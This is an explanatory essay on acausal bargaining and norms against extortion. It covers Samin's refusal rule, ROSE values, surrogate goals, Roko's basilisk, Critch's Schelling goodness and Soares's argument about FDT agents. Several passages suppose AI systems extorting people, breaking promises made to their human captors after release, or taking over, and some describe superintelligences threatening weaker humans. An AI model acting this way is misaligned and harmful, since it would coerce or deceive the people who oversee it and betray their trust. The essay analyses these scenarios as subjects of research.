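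The rule is harder to apply when the proposer can try again. Suppose a player is offered $1 out of $10, accepts such offers five times in nine, and will take an even split if the proposer returns with one. A proposer who starts with the low offer and moves to an even split if refused averages about $7.20. The player could ignore second offers, but would then miss good deals when the other side had honestly changed its mind after learning something new. Nobody in the discussion had a rule that allowed honest second offers without rewarding proposers who started low on purpose.

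### A game of chicken

Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats and commitments in 2024. His general procedure is to work out the fair result and, if the other side demands more, to give in just rarely enough that the other side would have done better by being fair.

In his game of chicken, two drivers who both go straight get −100 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 0. Samin takes 2 each as fair, because the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. Now suppose one driver has committed to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver expects

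5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100

This is less than 2 as long as *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent, so Samin's figure of 97 percent is correct. At 97 percent, the committed driver averages 1.85 and the driver who follows the rule averages −3.97. That is worse than the −1 the rule-following driver would get by always swerving, but much better than the −100 he would get by never swerving.

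The limit depends on which result counts as fair. If the fair result were 0 each, as when both swerve, the limit would be about 95 percent.

Samin argues that agents who follow this rule have little to fear from commitment races. They respond to a demand the same way whether or not the other side committed to it first, so the other side gains nothing by committing early.

### What the rule means for Alice's targets

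For extortion, the fair result is the default point, where Alice gets nothing. If Bob pays with probability *p*, her expected gain is $1,000 × *p* − $500 × (1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below 1/3. In general, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *d*), where *d* is the demand and *c* is what a punishment costs the extorter. The table shows how the threshold changes with that cost.

| Cost to Alice of punishing Bob | Bob must pay less often than | Bob's average loss at that limit if she threatens anyway |
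|---|---|---|
| **$50** | 5 percent | $9,600 |
| **$500** | 33 percent | $7,000 |
| **$2,000** | 67 percent | $4,000 |
| **$10,000** | 91 percent | $1,800 |

Samin's driver can give in 97 percent of the time because a crash is so bad for the other driver that even a small risk deters him. Alice risks only $500, so Bob has to refuse two threats out of three. Against an extorter who is committed to going ahead regardless, he still does better than someone who always refuses and so loses $10,000. If the other extorters threaten everyone who pays often enough to make threats profitable, paying just under a third of the time is better than always paying until about 14 percent of extorters are committed. Always refusing is better than always paying only until 10 percent are.

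When Alice cannot tell her targets apart, whether she is deterred depends on how likely they are to pay on average. She is deterred if fourteen of twenty targets always refuse, or if all twenty each pay slightly less than a third of the time. If she goes ahead anyway, the fourteen bear nearly all the loss in the first case, while in the second every target has the same expected loss of $7,000. The losses are equal only before the targets randomize, since about thirteen of them will then refuse and lose everything.

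A shared probability of refusing suits targets who have no contact, because each can work it out from Alice's demand and costs, and they don't have to settle which fourteen of them will refuse. They could all refuse instead, which is just as symmetrical, but they would lose more if the coalition failed. If Bob is certain that the others would all pay if he did, he has to be only about 86 percent sure that they would join him in the mixed policy before he adopts it, compared with 90 percent for always refusing.

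He can still gain by secretly planning to pay every time, because he then loses $1,000 when a threat arrives instead of an average of $7,000. The others can compensate by refusing more often. If one target always pays, the other nineteen must each pay less than 30 percent of the time. If six always pay, the other fourteen must each pay less than 5 percent of the time, and if seven do, the other thirteen cannot deter Alice even by always refusing. Targets must also refuse more often if punishing them improves her reputation, just as more full refusers would then be needed.

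Finally, Bob must roll only once per threat, even if Alice repeats her demand. If he rolled again each time she asked, and she asked three times before punishing him, he would pay about 70 percent of the time and she would make more than $550 on average.

### Objections to Samin's version

Samin advised treating even a stone with "Threat" written on it the same way as any other player. One reader replied that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder. If so, an extorter has a reason to look like a boulder, or at least to avoid modelling other people in any detail.

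Samin answered that the right response depends on why the boulder is there. If it came loose by itself, swerving doesn't encourage more boulders. If somebody sent it because drivers swerve, it is a threat, and drivers should respond as they would to any other threat. Another participant added that the real opponent is whoever sent the boulder, since that person profits. Companies do something similar when they use customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate to turn down complaints.

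Bob can apply this only if he knows whether the boulder is an accident or extortion. If he mistakes an accident for extortion and refuses to give way two times out of three, he loses $6,000 more on average than if he had given way. If he mistakes extortion for an accident, he pays in full, so extortion still works when it is disguised well enough.

Bob also needs to know the extorter's payoffs. If a target knows nothing about them, Samin recommends refusing outright. A target with some information can pay rarely enough to make the extortion unprofitable under any payoffs the target thinks possible. For example, if Bob thinks that punishing him would cost Alice somewhere between $50 and $500, he has to plan for $50 and pay less than 5 percent of the time. One reader warned against applying the rule to a bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. Repossession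 is in the bank's interest whether or not its warning works, so this isn't extortion.

State punishment is a harder case. Samin thought that threatening punishment purely as a deterrent wouldn't work on smarter people. A critic replied that a smart person should still take such threats seriously, because the state will punish offenders to deter everyone else. Samin answered that a society of smart people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly.

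Samin's rule protects him only if enough other people follow it too. A lone offender who refuses to be deterred is like the refuser whom Alice punishes as an example, and punishing him may still be worthwhile for the state because of its effect on others. The people following the rule would also have to agree on which laws are unfair. Samin described taxes as somewhat threat-shaped, but thought people want everyone to pay them so that good governments can function.

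Someone also asked whether people should revise their idea of fairness if others keep rejecting their offers. Samin thought agents dealing with aliens probably should not, and certainly should not move towards an uneven split. The questioner worried that without some revision, agents in complicated real situations might disagree so often that the rule would waste almost as much as never giving in.

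Nobody has derived the rule from a formal decision theory. Samin presents it as what agents following "logical decision theory", a family that includes UDT and FDT, would do. When a reader asked for a version of the theory that could be used to calculate these results, another recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party about a year earlier that this was an open problem. The arithmetic shows that Alice gains nothing by threatening someone who follows the rule, but not that Bob should follow it against an extorter who will threaten him regardless. One critic objected that extorters have the same incentive as targets to adopt policies that ignore what the other side does.

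### Bargaining that rewards threats

Samin's rule also requires a definition of the fair result. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumed a "magical" definition of fairness and left the details for later. Bargaining theory offers possible definitions, but some of them give more to whoever can do more harm.

John Nash's original solution to the bargaining problem treated what each side would get without a deal as fixed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended it to cases where the sides can influence those outcomes by making threats. Each player first chooses a threat to carry out if talks fail. The two then bargain, with the result of both threats as their disagreement point. Nash's 1950 version of the paper for the RAND Corporation describes two ways to reach a solution, from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

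When the players can pay each other in money, they split equally whatever they gain by avoiding the threats. A player therefore does best by choosing the threat that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. Suppose Alice threatens to press her button if the talks fail, which would lose her $500 and Bob $10,000. Agreeing not to press it saves them $10,500 in total, so an equal split leaves each $5,250 better off than if she had pressed it. Bob therefore pays Alice $4,750, far more than the $1,000 she has been demanding.

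Alice gains 50 cents for every extra dollar of harm she can threaten and loses 50 cents for every extra dollar that pressing the button would cost her. She therefore has a reason to invest in a more destructive button, even though she never expects to use it. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes a version for larger groups, in which each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus that of its opponents.

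Nash's solution relies on Alice carrying out her threat if the talks fail. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave the solution a firmer foundation by developing a suggestion Nash had made but not pursued. They applied similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they consider enforcing threats much less of a problem. So the solution may describe fairly well what hard bargainers will do. But targets who adopted it as their standard of fairness would be agreeing in advance to give in to whoever could hurt them most.

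### The ROSE value

Diffractor, the forum user whose work Treutlein recommended, proposed a more threat-resistant standard in 2022 and called it the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction".

With two players who can pay each other, one of them has the *initiative* and chooses an action first. The second player would normally respond with whatever is best for itself. Instead, the first player pays it just enough to choose the response that gives the two of them the largest total, and keeps the rest. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their payoffs from actions *a* and *b*, the most the first player can extract is

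*S*₁ = max over *a* of [ max over *b* of (*u*₁ + *u*₂) − max over *b* of *u*₂ ]

The second player then promises the first this amount in return for helping to reach the largest total possible in the whole game, *T*, and keeps everything above it. To treat the players equally, Diffractor averages the results of giving each of them the initiative. The first player's ROSE value is therefore

*T*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2

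With more players, the average covers every possible order.

Suppose Alice can press the button or leave it alone, and Bob can only pay or not pay. Their largest possible combined payoff is zero, since payments only move money between them. If Alice has the initiative and leaves the button alone, she extracts nothing. If she presses it, the combined payoff falls to −$10,500 and Bob's own payoff falls to −$10,000, so she extracts the difference, −$500. The harm to Bob cancels out because it lowers both figures equally. Bob can't extract anything either, so both players have a ROSE value of zero, and Bob owes Alice nothing, however much harm the button would do him.

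For games like this one, in which only one player can do anything besides pay, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions. Each player gets at least what it could secure alone, and the players waste nothing. Adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing, and the active player never loses by having more actions. Finally, a button that only destroys value doesn't change the result, a condition that rules out Nash's solution.

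The proof covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the other player does, but an extorter can make the damage conditional. Suppose Alice can switch on a device that presses the button automatically unless Bob pays her $1,000. Once it is on, Bob's best response is to pay, so he loses $1,000, she gains $1,000, and the total is zero. Alice can extract $1,000 when she has the initiative, and Bob still can't extract anything, so the formula gives her $500. If she set the payment at nearly everything Bob owns, the formula would give her nearly $5,000, slightly more than Nash's solution does.

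Diffractor recognised that the ROSE value still rewards conditional threats, but in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them rather than how much harm they would do. This helps when Alice can demand only a small sum, but not when she can demand everything. Diffractor later reported finding a different construction that provably avoids the problem, though it still needed much work.

### Making carried-out threats less harmful

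*Surrogate goals* and *safe Pareto improvements* are meant to reduce the damage when a threat fails. Baumann, who devised the Alice and Bob example, proposed surrogate goals in 2017. A target adopts an additional goal that it would not otherwise care about, hoping that extorters will threaten this goal instead of what it really values.

Suppose Bob starts treating the loss of a worthless vase as being as bad as the loss of his $10,000, and smashing the vase would cost Alice $400. If Bob pays half the time, Alice gains an average of $250 by threatening his money and $300 by threatening the vase, so she threatens the vase. Bob's average loss, measured by his original values, falls from $5,500 to $500. Both are better off, and neither had to persuade the other about what is fair.

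The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflicts between powerful AI systems, sets out what this requires in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Bob must give in to threats against the vase as often as he would to threats against his money, though he doesn't have to change his values in general. If he stopped paying because the vase is worthless, Alice would threaten the money again. Threatening the vase must also be cheaper for her, or she has no reason to switch.

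A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and it is "safe" if this holds however the parties would have played the original game. They can therefore agree to it even if each expects to win. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on chicken:

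| | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9 each | −2 each |
| **One dares, one swerves** | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| **Both swerve** | 3 each | 4 each |

The players commit to writing "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and then doing what their agreement prescribes for that pair of answers. If both write "dare", they crash only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. The other improved results come from an extra move that gives one player 8 and the other nothing, after which the winner compensates the loser. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem as before, but no result is worse for either of them and most are better.

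The argument relies on the assumption, stated explicitly in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. The players must also be able to make binding agreements before they play.

Alice and Bob can't use this method by themselves. In their original game, if Bob pays Alice $1,000 or nothing happens, neither player can do better without the other doing worse, so the payoffs for those two outcomes have to stay the same. But the new game has to rescale each player's payoffs by a fixed factor and shift them by a fixed amount. If such a change leaves two different payoffs for a player unchanged, it leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged, including the payoff from a clash.

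Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by bringing in an outsider. Alice and Bob could agree never to press the real button. If their written answers lead to a clash, they instead pay the outsider what the clash would have cost them, $500 from Alice and $10,000 from Bob. An outsider who put the chance of a clash at 10 percent could pay up to $1,050 in advance for this promise. If Alice and Bob split $1,050 equally, each is $525 better off whatever happens. Such arrangements exist for nearly every game in which the players' total payoff can vary, but agents without contact have no outsider to whom they can sell the promise.

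*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes another option for programs that can read each other, called renegotiation. Each player's program first works out what would happen by default. If the result is a conflict and the other program is also willing to renegotiate, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they switch to it if their proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half and the other 80 percent, and their default programs would set off a doomsday device. By renegotiating, they at least agree to fight without the device.

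DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, both players prefer to take part and neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the example, a clash would then cost Bob at most $1,000 and Alice nothing.

Such a guarantee would save Bob up to $9,000, but it would remove what deters Alice. If she loses nothing when a threat fails, threatening is worthwhile whenever there is any chance that he will pay. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as a form of moral hazard, in which agents demand more because they expect a clash to be mild. It therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands. One possible test is whether an agent would make the same demands if the other side weren't taking part. A stricter test is whether it would have made them without expecting the other side to take part.

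Timing matters under the stricter test. If Bob adopts his surrogate goal before deciding how to respond to threats, he makes that decision as someone who cares about the vase. If he decides first, he may take a harder line, knowing that only a vase is at risk. The Center also worries that people could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For instance, they might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval and then be unavailable to approve a useful change.

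Oesterheld has pointed out a more basic gap in the argument. Even if a surrogate goal is better for Bob than his old policy, that doesn't show he should adopt it, because a third policy, such as refusing every threat, might be better than both.

Surrogate goals can also weaken a coalition. Suppose fourteen of Alice's twenty targets refuse to pay. Punishing them all would normally cost her $7,000, or $500 each, and she would collect only $6,000 from the other six. If seven of the refusers have vases that she can smash for $100 each instead, her costs fall to $4,200 and extortion becomes profitable again. The vase owners lose nothing they really value, but the other seven refusers lose $10,000 each. If smashing a vase cost Alice $490, she would still prefer it to the normal punishment, but extortion would be unprofitable and those seven would be safe.

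## A norm against extortion and whom it would protect, 2010 to 2026

The best-known case of supposed acausal extortion is a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk. In July 2010, Roko Mijic suggested on LessWrong that a future superintelligent AI, otherwise benevolent, might commit itself to punishing people who had known it could exist but had not worked to create it. The AI could not affect the past, but people who foresaw the punishment might help build it. Roko drew on timeless decision theory, under which two agents who know each other's code can cooperate even if they live at different times. He argued that the later agent could use the same link to extort help from the earlier one. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, later wrote that Roko had meant this as a reason not to build such an AI.

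Roko reported that the idea had given someone nightmares. Yudkowsky took down the post and banned the subject from the forum for five years. He thought the argument was wrong, but he didn't want other people to become obsessed with it, and he worried that some variant might work. The ban probably made the idea much better known than the post would have. Some people still find the idea distressing, and one of them asked for a single clear reason not to worry in a LessWrong discussion active in January 2026.

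The consensus on the forum is that the argument fails, though people give different reasons. Yudkowsky objected that a friendly AI would have no incentive to punish anyone once it existed. But an updateless AI might still carry out a policy that had looked profitable earlier. He also objected that such extortion would require knowledge of the future AI that people don't have.

A participant in the later discussion explained why that knowledge matters. The AI would most like people to believe in the punishment without having to inflict it. It has a reason to punish people only if their behaviour depends on whether it really would, and nobody can model a superintelligence well enough to tell whether it would.

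The same is true of Alice if she has no other targets to impress. Suppose Bob pays with probability *p* if she is committed to pressing the button and with probability *b* if she is bluffing. Commitment pays better than bluffing only if

$1,000 × (*p* − *b*) > $500 × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 50 percent, Alice gains by committing only if Bob is over 25 percentage points more likely to pay a committed extorter than a bluffer. If he can't tell them apart, *p* equals *b*, and Alice wastes $500 whenever she punishes him. An extorter who committed herself without working this out could still punish him, but committing would have been a mistake.

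Other participants pointed out that a different AI might punish anyone who had helped the first one. The questioner replied that these possibilities need not cancel out, since an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to. The counterargument was that helping one AI into existence makes its rivals less likely to exist, and that giving in to the most aggressive extorter gives the others a reason to try extortion too. The questioner also thought that responding to the threat would change the chance of something significant happening by at least one in 1,000, while another participant's best guess was about one in ten billion.

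### Acausal normalcy

Critch had heard from a few people that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of someone they knew. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he blames the harm on a framing that focuses too much on the worst trades anyone can imagine.

In the usual story, a civilization that cares about animals and one that loves beautiful paperclips simulate each other. The first makes some paperclips, and in exchange the second gives some animals happy lives. Critch agrees that civilizations without contact could benefit each other, but he thinks they would do better to reason about each other than to run nested simulations. Payor's lemma shows how such reasoning can end. He also thinks it is inefficient to look for a single partner, because a civilization could work out what many others value and produce that, so that they would all reward it at once. Civilizations could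 also settle on norms and support them by refusing certain kinds of trade, which he calls an embargo.

An embargo on paying extorters would be a coalition against extortion. If Bob could work out that most agents would support such an embargo, he could expect other targets to refuse to pay without knowing what each of them wanted.

To find such norms, a civilization would have to reason about what agents who are reasoning about norms would agree on. Critch thinks people have long done roughly this in moral philosophy and, to some extent, theology. He expects respect for boundaries to be one of these norms. He defines a boundary as anything that keeps two regions roughly separate in their causes and effects, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. An agent respects a boundary if it deals with whoever is on the other side only with their consent.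 Critch claims that "copy each season's fashions" seems a shallower norm than "get my consent before entering my home" because only the second is about respecting a boundary. The same principle would require an alien civilization to get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of itself.

This norm would forbid Alice from pressing her button, because that would destroy something on Bob's side of a boundary. It also suggests a default point, in which everyone leaves everyone else alone. But it does not cover all extortion. When Alice asks for $1,000 to run her pump, she would cross no boundary by letting the flood come. The norm therefore permits her demand even if she would have run the pump anyway to protect her own goods, which would make it extortion.

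Critch notes that people often treat each other badly despite the norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. He also tries to reassure readers who fear that the norms might forbid a species to survive, arguing that most existing species want to exist and so would not have agreed to such a rule.

A reviewer on LessWrong accepted that acausal trade would rely more on abstract reasoning than on simulation, and that it makes sense to consider the whole acausal economy at once. The reviewer was less sure that its norms would resemble human morality, because human morality may reflect biases peculiar to people and to life on Earth. The norms may also depend on facts about the cosmos that nobody knows yet. For example, if most civilizations happened to hate logarithmic spirals, there would be a norm against them that we would not know about.

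The reviewer also thought that Critch had offered little compelling mathematics to support the idea of boundaries, and was not at all convinced that proofs are the right model of acausal trade. Searching for proofs is intractable, and nobody knows a natural way to extend the results far beyond programs like FairBot playing a prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer did expect superrationality to have some mathematical justification, but of a different kind.

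### Schelling goodness

Critch returned to the subject in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), which asks what agents would say about a norm if they were all trying to give the same answer. Such an answer is called a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling. For instance, two people might agree to meet in Paris during the day without setting a time or place, and then be unable to reach each other. Critch expects most people to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. The pair can be more confident in that choice if both know that the whole city has lost its phone network, because each then knows that the other is guessing too.

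They can be even more confident if ten strangers join the game. Suppose each person independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the tower. The chance that most of them choose it is about 75 percent in a group of 11 and 98 percent in a group of 101. Critch also describes what he calls the Schelling participation effect. Crossing Paris takes time, so people who are too unsure will not bother. In a larger group, each person is more confident of the answer and more likely to set out. Everyone knows this about the others, which makes them even more confident. The process needs a good enough start, such as one landmark that stands out from the rest.

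Critch defines the Schelling answer to a question *Q* in a population *P* as the answer its members would most often give if

- each of them answered separately, with little or no communication, and
- it were common knowledge that they were all trying to give the most common answer.

The population for the *cosmic* Schelling answer includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilization. An action is "Schelling-good" if the Schelling answer to "Is it good or bad?" is "good". The verdict applies with all else equal, so a Schelling-bad action can still be justified in an emergency.

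His main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking an agent's resources without permission in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Any civilization needs some stable control of resources to carry out its plans, and one that openly held that stealing is good would have to put great effort into guarding everything from everyone. Many kinds of agents could therefore notice that it is much easier to argue that stealing is bad than that it is good. They could also expect others to notice this, so they would settle on "bad". The argument also works between groups and between civilizations.

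Critch applies it to something close to extortion. He asks whether it is good or bad to threaten another civilization to take over its resources for one's own values, and is "pretty sure" the answer is "bad".

Critch gives an example of how a short argument can point to the wrong answer. Suppose 10 percent of the population say "good" for a simple reason, 20 percent say "bad" for a simple reason, and 70 percent say "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We would probably guess "bad", even though 80 percent say "good".

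The answer also depends on who is in the population. A Parisian reader first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, then asked Google's AI model Gemini, which gave the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French.

Another commenter thought Critch's question combined two separate questions. A civilization that steals only from outsiders might agree that "stealing" is Schelling-bad but find the question unnatural. If someone split the question in two, that civilization would expect the answers to be that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that stealing between groups is stealing at the next scale up, where the groups are members of something larger. He allowed that stealing from outsiders might be Schelling-better than stealing from one's own group.

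This reply assumes a larger group that can flourish or fail as a whole. Another commenter asked about stealing from civilizations with which we have no causal connection. We don't share a larger society with them in the ordinary sense, and the commenter could only hope that successful civilizations would apply the norms they had learned from dealing with their neighbours to unconnected civilizations too. An extorter could make the same distinction, condemning threats against her partners while allowing them against strangers.

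Dai doubted that stealing would be an issue for every civilization. When he writes software with AI agents, he often shuts down one that has gone wrong and reclaims its resources. A civilization made up entirely of agents loyal to one central superintelligence might work the same way, and might have taken over its planet by conquest. Its members might think that stealing is good because asking permission wastes resources, or never think about stealing at all. Critch answered that he stipulates in his definition that everyone is considering the same question, and does not assume that real civilizations are.

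### Knowing the norm and following it

That answer keeps the definition intact, but it also means that agreement on a verdict in a hypothetical game does not show that anyone obeys or enforces the norm. Critch acknowledges this. He has known communities in which everyone would have named "bad" as the expected answer about premarital sex, while most people were having it. He also imagines a norm that 1 percent of the cosmos follows and 99 percent ignores. It could still be the Schelling answer if it were easy to see that it works better than its opposite.

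Alice could therefore answer correctly that extortion is bad and still threaten Bob, because following the norm, unlike stating it, would cost her $20,000 if all twenty of her targets would pay. Likewise, Bob may be certain that everyone condemns extortion and still doubt that enough targets will risk $10,000 to resist it.

The participation effect may not help him either. The Eiffel Tower only has to get more votes than any other landmark, but Alice profits unless more than two-thirds of her targets refuse. The table shows what happens if each target independently refuses with 60 percent probability.

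| Number of targets | Chance that most refuse | Chance that enough refuse to deter Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| **11** | 75 percent | 30 percent |
| **101** | 98 percent | 8 percent |

A larger group makes the outcome more certain, whether enough targets refuse to deter Alice or too few do. If each of 101 targets refused with a probability of 75 percent, the chance of deterring her would be about 97 percent. But a large group helps only if the targets already expect more than two-thirds of the others to refuse. If they expect fewer, Critch's feedback works against them, because each target who loses confidence gives the rest a reason to pay.

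Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked why he should act on cosmic Schelling answers at all. He suspected that the Schelling answer to "Should you follow your own morality or the cosmic Schelling answer?" is to follow your own. Critch thought that sounded reasonable. He claims only that the cosmic answer deserves some weight, partly because agents that follow simple and widely acceptable norms are easier for others to recognise as partners. Someone who refuses extortion gains from being recognisable only if the extorter recognises him, or if other targets recognise him and are then more willing to refuse.

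### The cosmic host

Critch tries to infer the norms from what civilizations need in order to function. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says much less about the norms' content and more about why we might owe them respect. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024), a draft written as a list of claims, uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligent AI systems, beings who are simulating our world, or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists because there are several independent ways it could. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

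The host could influence places it cannot reach by predicting how agents there behave and letting its predictions affect what it does in places those agents care about. Distant agents could reward each other for keeping a norm this way, but an acausal extorter would use the same method. To distinguish the two, an agent would need to know the host's default, meaning what it would have done if it had not been trying to influence anyone. A cosmic host's default is even harder to discover than Alice's.

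Members of the host might share norms because advanced civilizations come to want similar things, or because they predict and adjust to one another. Bostrom notes that even enemies can favour the same norm, as when two countries at war both wish someone strong enough would force them to stop. He gives both prudent and moral reasons for respecting such norms. A passenger in a shared sleeping compartment on a train may owe it to the others to leave the window open if they have all asked for that, even if he is strong enough to close it. The host may also know more about morality than we do. Bostrom recommends humility, given "our present inferior status", and wants any superintelligence that people build to be a good cosmic citizen.

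How much protection a weak agent would get depends on whose preferences count. Bostrom lists several possible rules, including one vote per person, per civilization or per joule of free energy, and extra votes for the more powerful. He says that we shouldn't pick the rule we find fairest and insist on it regardless of what the cosmic order is. Alice's targets would outvote her by twenty to one if each person had one vote, but with one vote per dollar, their $200,000 would not be enough to ban extortion if she owned more than that. Deferring to a norm that powerful agents made for their own benefit would have much the same result as paying them.

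### Starting with similar agents

A LessWrong user who had also written about trades between people and AI systems made a more gradual proposal, crediting most of the idea to a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The user was replying to someone who hoped that an AI would be kind to weaker agents in case it was in a simulation testing for kindness. The user objected that the AI could not know what its simulators valued, since they might be crystal people who don't want anyone to break rocks.

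The user would begin with a small set of agents who can all see that they belong together. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into equally real branches. The first agreement would be among the winners of the race to build advanced AI, whether people or AI systems, in all the branches that have split off since the release of ChatGPT. Because these winners would share a recent history, they would have some idea of one another's values. Once they had learned to coexist, their coalition could make agreements with the winners in branches that split off earlier, and eventually with agents outside the quantum multiverse. Each step would be harder than the last. The user thought trade with beings in worlds where logic itself works differently was worth trying eventually, but might well fail completely.

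Similar agents are a more promising start for a coalition than the whole cosmos, because they are the most likely to give each other the strong evidence that refusing together requires. But the number of refusers needed to deter an extorter depends on how many targets she has, and many of them may be outside the coalition. If Alice has twenty targets, fourteen similar agents are enough. If she has 100, deterring her takes 67 refusers, and the fourteen would lose $140,000 between them without stopping her. Unless extorters could recognise its members, an early coalition would therefore have to pay any extorter with many other targets, and start refusing only after it had grown.

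The proposal also counts only winners as parties to the first agreement. People in a branch where an AI system had taken over would depend on winners elsewhere who cared about them.

### Agents with nothing to offer

In 2022, five years after he and Yudkowsky published their paper on FDT, Soares took up the question of whether anyone would protect such people. He wanted to correct the impression that agents who follow FDT are friendly. These agents take one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's forecast depends on their choice. They take both boxes if someone fills them without making a forecast. An FDT agent cooperates with its twin but defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, since the rock will do the same thing either way.

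Soares argued that people could easily be in the position of the rock. In his example, they have locked up an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and they offer to release it if it will leave them half of the reachable universe. After inspecting it, they estimate a 50 percent chance that it will keep its promise. They release it because a quarter of the universe on average seems better than their alternatives. But they would also have released a dishonest AI that looked the same to them, so this one gains nothing by keeping its word. To make a real bargain, they would have to understand the AI well enough that their decision depended on what it would actually do later. Soares thinks anyone who could do that could probably build a friendly AI in the first place.

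Soares does allow one way in which agents like the rock could be safe. An FDT agent would spare them if enough of the others it met cooperated only with agents that did so. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating with everyone earns $5 a game. An agent that exploits rocks earns $10 from each rock and $1 from each of their protectors, who defect against it. If protectors make up a share *w* of the players and rocks the rest, sparing the rocks is better when

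$5 > $10 × (1 − *w*) + $1 × *w*

or when *w* is above 5/9, about 56 percent. Soares expects the real figure, weighted by wealth, to be far too low. Distant aliens might still pay an AI to preserve some people, but he thinks they would do so out of compassion, and that their decision theory would have little to do with it.

His examples concern agents that take what they want, which a norm against extortion does not forbid. An extorter needs the target to do something, such as hand over a password or make a payment. Someone strong enough to seize Bob's $10,000 does not need to threaten him. Weak agents would therefore also need a norm against stealing, and the norm against extortion could even harm them. Soares, for example, considers people who plan to punish simulated copies of an AI unless it shares the universe with them. He calls this a threat and expects an FDT agent to ignore it.

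### A norm among the powerful

The person who had asked about Roko's basilisk suggested that superintelligences might agree never to extort from each other but still extort from people. Most of us have no qualms about killing microbes with soap, and there might be a similar gap between superintelligences and everyone below them. One participant replied that AI systems without human values would probably differ from one another as much as they differ from us, so they would have no special reason to form an alliance against people. The participant also thought there might be a general norm against extortion, because carrying out threats wastes resources that everyone could use. The questioner answered that the AI systems would still share an interest in getting people to help bring them into existence.

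It would not be hard to explain why a norm against extortion failed to protect weaker agents. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* noted that the usual argument for being nice to others is that they will then be nice to you, which is less compelling to an agent that has little to fear from them. It is also unclear who counts as "others". Humans might not be advanced enough to qualify, or they might already have marked themselves as defectors by how they treat animals, so that others may treat them the same way.

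A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* proposed a different Schelling answer, that it is *good* to exploit sentient beings who have no effective power. Critch thought this was probably wrong. He argued that sentient beings in general would like some insurance in case they become powerless, so they would want a norm of mercy and expect others to want one too. He was less confident of this norm than of the norm against stealing, and didn't claim to know how widely it is followed.

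The value of such insurance depends on an agent's chance of needing it. Suppose that exploiting a weaker agent is worth $1,000, that being exploited costs $10,000, and that an agent's own mercy is reliable evidence that stronger agents will be merciful to it. If it has a probability *s* of ending up among the weak, mercy is the better policy when

*s* × $10,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000

which is true when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. As in ECL, an agent that is sure of staying at the top has no such reason unless it is updateless. Critch also suggested that aliens, or beings watching our world from outside, might judge us by how we treat sentient life here. The commenter replied that the most powerful aliens we meet first would probably be even more expansionist than we are, and doubted that such aliens would care much about the weak.

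Another commenter tried to find where the norm would stop applying by listing AI systems, grass, trees, ants, chickens, dogs and chimpanzees. The commenter thought coordination norms obviously made sense between agents whose power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and perhaps only if they can communicate or adapt to each other. The commenter also suspected that an agent would have to be able to model the acausal economy to take part in it. Critch agreed that boundary norms protect grass much less than people, but warned against treating small values as zero because of the moral implications at larger scales.

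If extorters cannot tell members of a coalition from outsiders, a large enough coalition also protects outsiders who have never heard of it. But a superintelligent extorter could surely tell a person from another superintelligence, so it could honour the norm among its equals and still threaten people.

People's inability to model a superintelligence well enough to bargain with it would keep them out of the coalition, but it may also be their best protection against distant extorters. They cannot tell whether a distant superintelligence's threats are real, so it gains nothing by making them real. That protection ends if the extorter arrives and can show people what it will do.
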